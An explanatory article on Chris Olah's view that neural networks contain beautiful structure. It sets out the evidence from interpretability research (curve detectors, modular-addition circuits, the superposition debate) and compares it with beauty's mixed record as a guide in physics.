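# Chris Olah on beauty as a guide to interpretability research

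## What has Chris Olah said about beauty in neural networks?

Chris Olah has repeatedly called the insides of neural networks beautiful since 2020. He is a Canadian machine-learning researcher and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and activations. He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, edited the online journal Distill, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he was leading interpretability research as of June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

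Olah has made three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The first is that neural networks contain beautiful structure. The second is that researchers in a field without settled standards do well to follow their tastes, including their aesthetic taste. The third is that a sufficiently rich and striking pattern shows that an observation is real. He made these claims in different places, and he has made only the first often.

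### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the neuron's output, or activation, is

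max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is a constant belonging to that neuron. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A procedure called gradient descent starts from random values and adjusts every weight slightly, over and over, in the direction that reduces the network's error on its training examples. The engineers end up with a system that can tell a hundred kinds of dog apart, and with no account of how it does so.

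In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah compared a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary instructions and the activations to its memory, so reverse-engineering the program requires studying both. He contrasted reverse engineering with saliency maps, an older technique that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. A saliency map may show where the evidence for "dog" was in the image, but not the algorithm that turned the evidence into an answer.

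Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a Distill article about the image-recognition network InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents with a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Strong positive weights connect it to a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and to a wheel detector in the lower part. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can see from these weights that the network identifies a car, roughly, as windows above wheels.

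Many neurons do not match one clean feature in this way, though *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarked that it would be convenient if they all did. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. However, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and Olah had misread the original evidence for it.

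### Structure where the authors expected a mess

Olah's team at OpenAI took early microscopy as their model and spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons and the connections between them in InceptionV1, a leading image classifier in 2015 with about 10,000 neurons. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had expected "something quite messy" but found "beautiful rich structures, often with symmetry to them."

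Olah and his colleagues' account of how the network recognises dogs' heads gives an idea of what they meant by beauty. Over three layers, the network maintains two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. This is more orderly than responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which would be simpler. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast, and at the end a further group of neurons responds to heads facing either way. A neuron for "head with neck" responds to a head only on the side of the neck where the head ought to be. They said they were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn this. They found a different symmetry in the circuits for detecting curves, where the weights rotate along with the angle of the curve.

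Olah put the claim more strongly a few months later in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for the computer-vision conference CVPR. After several examples of circuits, he wrote that neural networks are "full of beautiful structure" for anyone who takes the time to look. On the next slide, he asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and answered with experiments. In one, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

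The same slides give reasons to be careful with the word "full", since in 2020 the general statement about neural networks rested mostly on the better-understood third of one vision model. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers than in the later ones. He also noted that some other networks, such as ones trained to play Atari games, mostly didn't seem to learn meaningful features of this kind, and listed the reason as an open question.

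### A biological kind of beauty

Olah (2023) explained what sort of beauty he had in mind in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on his Anthropic team's long-term hopes. He was responding to the complaint, shared by many researchers, that deep learning's success is scientifically boring because adding layers and making models bigger reduces the error, and elegant ideas often turn out to be unnecessary. The best-known statement of this view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision and concluded that general methods using ever more computing power had beaten methods that built in researchers' own understanding.

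Olah replied that people who find deep learning dull are looking at the training procedure, which is indeed simple, rather than at what it produces. Evolution is also a simple process, variation and selection repeated for a very long time, yet people admire the living things it has produced. Olah proposed looking at neural networks in the same way, with gradient descent in the place of evolution, and called their appeal "a kind of biological beauty".

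In his reply, Olah concedes nearly everything Sutton claimed about how to build AI. A network can owe all its abilities to scale and still have an orderly internal structure. Olah's view conflicts more sharply with another passage of the essay, in which Sutton called the contents of minds irredeemably complex and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Sutton was warning people against building such simplifications into their systems. But if his remark also holds for the contents of trained networks, mechanistic interpretability has poor prospects, and Olah is betting that it does not hold for them.

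In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah observed that analogies to physics often encourage people to look at the big picture, while analogies to biology suggest looking more closely at details and internal structure. Josh Batson, a colleague at Anthropic, later wrote in *Interpretability* (2026) that trained networks resemble biological systems in being full of idiosyncrasies and accidents of their history as well as robust structures, and that researchers still lack a strong theory of how these structures arise.

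So biological beauty can include a good deal of mess, and Olah uses the idea of beauty a little loosely. In 2020 he and his co-authors admired symmetry, and they called one family of neurons "simple and elegant" once they had understood it. In 2023 he admired the abundance that a simple rule produces. A network could have that abundance without any symmetry. It would still be beautiful in the way that a rainforest is, but it would be much harder to reverse-engineer.

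Near the end of the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman credited Olah with two goals for the field, safety and beauty. This is slightly stronger than what Olah wrote in the 2023 note, where safety is the goal and beauty is a reason the work would be worth doing even if safety concerns were less pressing. Olah repeated his comparison with evolution, imagining someone who complains that evolution is boring because it is only a few simple rules. He claimed that networks contain "a lot of very deep beauty" and that looking for it is worth the effort, but he did not present beauty in the interview as a guide to choosing research.

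### Taste in a field without a paradigm

The advice about taste comes from a side note in *Interpretability Dreams* and depends on an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn distinguished "normal science", when a community of researchers shares a paradigm, from periods when it has none, either because one never formed or because a crisis has weakened the old one. A pre-paradigmatic field, in this sense, has no agreed objects of study, methods or standards.

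In 2020, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm. Researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it, and what counted as a good result. Some wanted benchmarks, as in the rest of machine learning, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which researchers make claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They also noted that researchers without a paradigm struggle to be productive.

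By 2023 Olah had concluded that a field like interpretability is "particularly well-served by researchers exploring and following their personal tastes ...". He expected this to be a better way of gathering the observations that may one day ground the field than explicitly working backwards from safety goals to the research they require, because the field needed to understand its subject better before it could move towards its goals.

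Olah's claim is a forecast about which of two ways of working will yield more, and it applies only while the field lacks a paradigm, so it is narrower than a general defence of beauty in science. Aesthetics is one of several tastes that a researcher might follow. Olah did not write that a beautiful explanation is more likely to be true, and he gave no examples of discoveries that aesthetic taste had led to. He also asked readers to treat the whole text as a colleague's informal ideas, which could very possibly contain mistakes. His own taste includes a dislike of leaving the understanding of networks to AI systems.

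Olah came closest to giving methodological advice in the 2024 interview when he argued that it helps science to have people who are "almost irrationally dedicated" to particular hypotheses, because even a wrong hypothesis can be productive if someone pushes it far enough. He borrowed an example from his colleague Tom Henighan. The people who developed early engines believed in caloric, a substance that supposedly flowed from hot objects to cold ones. This argument is a reason to persist with an idea, whatever first drew a researcher to it.

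### When striking structure counts as evidence

Researchers who rely on taste in an unfamiliar field need a way to tell discoveries from illusions. Olah and Jermyn addressed this problem in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note from March 2024. They argued that scientists in a mature field often know which hypotheses are in play and can choose a single measurement to decide between them, whereas scientists in a young field don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist listing the possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and careful measurement would not have added it to the list.

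Settling on numbers too early can even do harm. Olah and Jermyn gave an example from their own team, which had been testing a change to how it trained a tool for extracting features. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the researchers found that they were misleading only when they inspected the features themselves.

They proposed a test for qualitative observations that they called the signal of structure. It is any structure in the observations that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source" and must therefore reflect some structure in the object under study, whether or not anyone understands it yet. They described it as an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test assesses whether chance could explain the evidence for a particular hypothesis, ideally one stated in advance. With the signal of structure, a researcher finds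 a complex pattern that nobody predicted and rules out noise and artefact because neither could produce anything close to it.

Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells. A flawed microscope can produce a flare or a distortion, but not rows of little compartments. Even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out, selective reporting could not have created the cells. Another example is DeepDream, a technique that repeatedly alters an image to strengthen the responses of neurons in a network, until elaborate forms fill the picture. They argued that these forms are too complex to be noise and could only have come from the network. They made the same argument about the weights between curve detectors.

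Complexity is not enough by itself, however. Some saliency maps look highly structured, but much of that structure, such as the outline of a dog, comes from the photograph the researcher fed into the network. Olah and Jermyn concluded that the striking appearance of such maps is no evidence about the network, and that the evidence has to come from some other argument or experiment, but they did not dismiss the maps as worthless. When several things interact, such as a network and an input, a researcher has to consider each as a possible source of the pattern. Olah and Jermyn added that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research in general.

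Passing the test shows only that something is there. Olah and Jermyn accepted that people could still disagree about what the curve-detector weights mean. They also described the structure in such patterns as striking, compelling and complex, but did not call the patterns beautiful. This matters to anyone who wants to defend aesthetic judgement by appealing to the signal of structure. An ugly tangle could pass the test if it were intricate enough, while a small, elegant pattern could fail because a few tidy elements are more likely to arise by chance.

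### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Olah has continued to describe neural networks as things that grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in 2025 that Olah is fond of saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In March 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video link to Cosyne, a neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to post it online, but an attendee described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the attendee, Olah responded to the criticism that scaling is "just engineering, not science" by saying that evolution is also endless tinkering and that it built the human brain. By this account, he used the comparison to argue that AI models would probably get a lot better, whereas in 2023 he had used it to argue that they were beautiful. The attendee accepted much of the technical case but was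 still more interested in the intelligence of worms.

On 25 May 2026 Olah spoke at the Vatican, at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, he said the AI systems that have grown out of human thought and speech are "far more subtle, odd, and beautiful than science fiction prepared us for". In 2020 he had used the word "beautiful" for circuits in a vision model, and now he applied it to whole AI systems. He neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier advice about taste. He was also less purely enthusiastic about what is inside these systems. He said his team kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant.

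## Has the beautiful structure found in networks proved real?

Some of the structure has held up very well, mostly in small parts of networks that researchers have studied closely. The claim that whole networks are orderly is more contested, and researchers were still publicly debating it in November 2026.

### Curve detectors

The best-tested example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels and has a different preferred orientation. These neurons take input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so the connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a grid of weights, in this case five by five. Olah and colleagues plotted this grid for two detectors with the same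 orientation and found the strong positive weights lying along the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore fires most when short pieces of curve line up along a longer arc. An early detector for the opposite orientation inhibits it. When the orientations of both detectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the pattern of weights rotates by the same amount.

Convolution guarantees that a network will treat a curve the same way wherever it appears in the image. InceptionV1 has no such guarantee for rotation built into its design, but it learned that symmetry from training photographs that contain curves at every angle.

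Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Some come from visual neuroscience. For example, they rotated images that excited one neuron and saw its response fade as the next neuron in the family began to respond. In the most demanding test, they set every weight of a new circuit by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had read from the network, and the new circuit imitated the original curve detectors well. This probably would not have worked if they had misread the weights.

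They also admitted that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit, and that the neurons might occasionally fire for something other than curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to split a network's activations into many features with few active at once. This recovered further curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones and were not apparent from any single neuron. The symmetry was therefore more complete than the neurons alone had suggested.

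### A feature found first in a network and then in mice

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious thing to find in a vision system than curve detectors. These neurons in InceptionV1 respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected them and were confused by them at first, so in this case they saw the elegance only after they understood the neurons.

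*Zoom In* also reported that neuroscientists had suggested animals might have such detectors. In the 2024 Lex Fridman interview, Olah said that follow-up work had since found them in rodents. The study that fits this description is *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023). Ding and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural scenes and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. They used the network to generate sets of images that differed as much as possible while each still strongly excited a chosen neuron, then showed the images to the mice and confirmed that the real neurons responded.

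For many neurons, the images had a fixed pattern in one part of the field of view and a texture that could shift freely in the other. The border between the two parts tended to match object boundaries where the fineness of detail changed. This is close to what a high-low frequency detector does, though Ding and colleagues were studying which changes a neuron ignores, not testing the 2020 prediction. The artificial model used in the middle of the experiment could have introduced a pattern of its own, so the final step with live mice matters. The study's result is the strongest evidence that any of the structure in InceptionV1 is more than a peculiarity of artificial networks.

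### Addition on a clock

Researchers can explain a very small network almost completely. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) that learned to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed jump called grokking.

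The network had learned to add by rotating. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/p multiplied by a whole number and p is the size of the clock. Standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

then give the position of the sum. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

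cos(w(a + b − c))

for a few different values of w. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term is at its maximum for the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock, the simplest choice of w is 30 degrees per hour. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores cos(30° × 12) = 1, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87. Adding a second term with w = 150 degrees widens the gap. The answer 2 scores another 1, for a total of 2, while 1 and 3 each score −0.87, for a total of 0. The best wrong answers are now 0 and 4, which each total 1. Using several frequencies therefore separates the right answer from its neighbours far better than using one.

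Nanda and colleagues found five such frequencies in their main network, and a sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing those frequencies from the network ruined its performance, while removing the others did little harm. The network learned to use trigonometry during training, without being programmed to do so. The result is lovely, and the removal experiments support it well for this network on this task.

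### When an elegant reading is not enough

Mathematicians know modular addition as one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such tasks in the same way. Their proposal used representation theory, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. On their account, the network scores each answer c by

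tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, which gives the largest possible trace. The clock is a special case, since the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for this scheme in networks trained on several groups, although the particular representations a network used varied from one training run to the next.

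Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and interpreted them differently. A coset is a block of operations that share a certain property, such as all the rearrangements that move the object in place 2 to place 4. If the first rearrangement does this and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, their combination must move the object in place 2 to place 1, and the network can reject every answer that does not. Enough checks of this kind leave only one answer. Stander and colleagues pointed out that a neuron sorting operations into cosets will also produce the patterns that representation theory predicts, so finding those patterns could not show that the network was multiplying matrices.

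In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested both earlier explanations more strictly. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove its accuracy without trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. With a fuller account that drew on both, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects, and the proof ran about three times faster than checking every input.

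The earlier readings had each identified something real. The representation-theory account was the more beautiful of the two because it covered many groups with one formula and included a result already established, but it was incomplete. Even the improved account left more than half of the networks without the 95% guarantee.

### Patterns from random networks

Sometimes a pattern found in a network has little to do with what the network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They argued that this is the same problem as in a 2009 experiment, which gave the paper its title. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of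 the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running very many statistical comparisons.

Sparse autoencoders are among these methods. When researchers applied them to Pythia language models with random weights, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, the usual summary scores for interpretability were similar to those for the trained models. One possible reason is that text already has the relevant structure and a random network largely preserves it. If so, the text is the "other source" that Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure is supposed to exclude.

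Even so, some sparse autoencoder features in the trained models clearly came from learned computation, while those in the random models were mostly simple, often tied to a single word or fragment of a word. The average score does not distinguish the two sets of features. Méloux and colleagues recommended testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. The evidence for the curve detectors is much stronger because it includes the weights themselves and a working reconstruction.

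### The cat, the car and superposition

All these examples concern selected parts of networks or very small networks. A polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, became the best-known reason to doubt that the rest of a network is as tidy. Olah and colleagues insisted in 2020 that the neuron was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. They also explained that such neurons are a serious obstacle because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

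Superposition, their explanation, relies on a fact of geometry. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Suppose the network gives each feature i a direction dᵢ of length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A later neuron that reads off feature j along its direction gets

fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(dᵢ · dⱼ),

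where the sum runs over all the other features. The second term is interference. It stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are present at once, so a network could afford to store cars and dogs in the same neurons if photographs seldom contained both. Researchers looking at one neuron would then see an arbitrary mixture, and they would have to untangle the network before they could study it.

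In October 2026, Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was mostly a mistake. He re-examined the circuit that had introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron would have to read it back out, and Cammarata found that none did. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, the sort of shared feature he and his co-authors had ruled out.

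In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he judged that 99–100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They did not show the strange mixtures that would be expected if networks combined unrelated things when they ran out of neurons.

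Cammarata reported similar results for language models. A neuron in these models can have positive or negative activations, and he calls each sign a pole. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 OpenAI project that he had started, only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

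Cammarata explained most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is plausible if researchers can watch it happen in training, as Cammarata says he has. Without that check, the idea could explain almost any mixture, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Cammarata also warned that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing and on how weak an activation one includes.

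### Replies to Cammarata

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata had stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reported. Hilton's objection is compatible with much of what Cammarata found, since a person can recognise nearly every word in a book and still have little idea of the plot.

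In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provided more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the measured neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of what each neuron does, an AI judge could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, however. Tigges and colleagues also accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

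*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), separate work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good support for Cammarata on the narrow question of whether individual neurons make sense.

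Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token, a word or piece of a word, to limit the rise in error to Goodfire's 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number rose much less in some other families, only 1.4-fold in one. These counts measure how much there is to read, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested whether 90% of it is readable.

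Superposition may also survive elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Many more features have to share that space, but superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Polysemantic neurons were never conclusive evidence for or against superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explained that a network could give every feature its own perpendicular direction and still have polysemantic neurons, because the directions did not line up with the neurons.

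### Same picture, different insides

Cammarata's retrained networks suggest that order depends partly on architecture. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that it also depends on how a network was produced. They used small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones that interested them from slightly altered versions. Each network draws one image by computing a colour for every position. They then used gradient descent to train similar networks to draw the same images.

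The networks drew nearly identical pictures but had different internal structures. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the trained network warped the picture haphazardly. Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's internal structure fractured, because it split what should have been one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled, because it mixed things that should have been separate.

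This result fits poorly with Olah's comparison between gradient descent and evolution, because a process closer to evolution produced the order and gradient descent produced the mess. However, human visitors selected the pictures, and each trained network had to copy only one image. A network that has to recognise millions of different photographs would benefit much more from learning a general rule. That large models are fractured in the same way remains a hypothesis.

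## Has beauty been a reliable guide in physics?

Beauty has guided physicists to some of their greatest discoveries, but it has also led them to distrust a very good theory and to expect particles that have not appeared. Interpretability research is too young to have a comparable record, so the history of physics is a natural place to look for evidence.

### Dirac's equations

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, argued in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963) that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, at least for someone with sound insight, since a small disagreement may clear up later. His example was a story he had heard from Erwin Schrödinger, who was looking for a beautiful equation to describe the electron and found one that respected Einstein's relativity. It gave the wrong results for hydrogen, so Schrödinger dropped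 it for some months and then published a rougher version that ignored relativity and fitted the data. The first equation had failed because it left out the electron's spin, which nobody yet knew about.

The story supports a weaker moral. The equation Schrödinger dropped, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, describes particles without spin, so he was right to doubt it as a theory of the electron. Dirac also mentioned that Werner Heisenberg had arrived at quantum mechanics slightly earlier by keeping close to measurements of the light that atoms emit, so seeking beauty was not the only approach that worked.

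Dirac's own equation, from his 1928 paper "The Quantum Theory of the Electron", is better evidence. In special relativity, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴,

where c is the speed of light. The Klein–Gordon equation uses this relation as it stands. Dirac wanted the energy to appear only to the first power, partly for technical reasons, and wrote

E = c(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃) + βmc².

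Squaring this has to give back the first formula, with no leftover terms such as p₁p₂. No ordinary numbers α and β can do that, but 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices, can. Using these matrices gave Dirac's description of the electron four parts. Two corresponded to the two directions of its spin, which he had not assumed. The other two seemed to describe electrons with negative energy, which made no obvious sense. Dirac first tried to connect them with the proton, and then in 1931 predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in cosmic rays the following year. The mathematics led Dirac to the positron before it was observed, but he never had to choose between beauty and evidence, because his equation also fitted what physicists already knew about hydrogen.

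The same taste made Dirac distrust quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Physicists who calculated with it got infinite corrections to the electron's mass and charge. They dealt with these by renormalisation, in which only the sum of the original mass and its correction has to match the measured mass, so the infinities cancel. Dirac would have accepted this for small corrections, but he found it illogical for infinite ones. He knew the results agreed with experiment to many significant figures, but he suspected that the agreement was a fluke.

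Theory and experiment now agree on the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson gave physicists a better reason to trust renormalization by showing why predictions at ordinary energies depend so little on what happens at the very short distances where the infinities arise. Dirac's sense of beauty was therefore a poor guide to a theory that already worked.

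### Naturalness and the missing superpartners

Particle physicists have also used a more specific standard called naturalness, the expectation that a theory should not depend on finely balanced cancellations between large numbers. The best-known case is the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Its mass is 125 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. Quantum fluctuations involving heavier particles should push this mass up. Roughly,

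(observed mass)² = (original mass)² + correction,

and the correction is about as large as the square of the energy at which new physics enters. Suppose that this energy is 10¹⁶ GeV, close to where some theories have three of the forces of nature merge. The correction is then about 10³², while the observed value is 125², or about 1.6 × 10⁴. The original term has to cancel the correction to roughly one part in 10²⁸. This leaves aside the "loop factors" in the full calculation, which change the figure somewhat. Popular accounts often speak of fourteen matching digits, because they compare the masses and not their squares.

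No known law forbids such a cancellation, but it looks like an extraordinary coincidence, and many physicists took it as a sign that something was missing from the theory.

Physicists often credit this kind of reasoning with a success from 1974. The neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, comes in two versions with slightly different masses, and calculations with the three quarks then known gave a difference that was far too large. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had proposed a fourth quark, charm, that would cancel most of the excess. The cancellation gets worse as the charm quark gets heavier, so Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee could use the measured difference to estimate the charm quark's mass at about 1.5 GeV. Later in 1974, two laboratories discovered a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark, with a mass of 3.1 GeV, about twice their estimate for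 a single charm quark. However, Gaillard and Lee started from a measured quantity, whereas nobody can measure the two terms in the Higgs calculation separately.

For the Higgs, the favourite remedy was supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' corrections have the opposite sign, so most of the total cancels automatically. The remainder is small only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs. In *Lost in Math?*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2019) cites a 2001 prediction by Gordy Kane that the partners' masses could not be very much larger than that of the Z boson (91 GeV) "if this whole approach is valid".

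Experimenters have not found the particles that supersymmetry predicts. In *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) excluded gluinos, the partners of gluons, below 2.25 TeV, about 25 times the mass of the Z boson, and squarks, the partners of quarks, up to 1.7 TeV. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026) later reinterpreted thirteen searches to cover models in which the lightest partner may live long enough to travel before it decays. For one such model, it set a lower limit of 1.8 TeV on the gluino's mass. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026), an overview, reported no significant excess of events in any of the analyses it covered.

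Takahashi (2026) warned in *Supersymmetric model assumptions* that these limits, which apply to simplified models, may not carry over to realistic ones, where particles can decay in more ways. Heavy partners would also still greatly reduce the cancellation needed. By the same rough arithmetic as before, partners at 2.25 TeV would require a cancellation of about one part in 300, which is awkward but far less extreme than one part in 10²⁸. So the LHC results have refuted the confident forecasts of the early 2000s but not supersymmetry in general. Physicists have not agreed on how large a coincidence is too large to accept.

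### Hossenfelder's argument and the replies

Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist, focuses on this failure in her book *Lost in Math: How Beauty Leads Physics Astray* (2018). She points out that quantum field theory and general relativity work so well that experimenters struggle to find anything wrong with them. With current technology, a collider that could reach the energies where quantum gravity matters would be about the size of the Milky Way. Because evidence is so scarce, physicists judge new theories by other standards, and she thinks they rely too much on beauty, simplicity and naturalness.

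She then argues that these standards depend on what people already believe. For example, the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun because the stars showed no yearly shift in position. If the Earth moved, the stars would have to be so far away that Brahe, who thought that God loved "appropriate order", found the distance absurd, but they are that far away. Butterfield agrees that judgements of beauty are fallible, depend on history and have no secure connection with truth. He replies that physicists who appeal to beauty already admit this, and that Hossenfelder makes them sound more naive than they are. He suggests that string theorists would now defend their theory mainly by its technical merits, such as the calculations it allows about black holes.

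She then treats the LHC's results as a test of naturalness and concludes that it "is just not correct". She also has a more basic objection, which would apply even if the LHC had found superpartners. To call a cancellation improbable, a physicist needs to know how probable the other possible values were, and nobody knows this for the constants of nature because we can observe only one universe. This is perhaps her best argument, and Butterfield endorses it.

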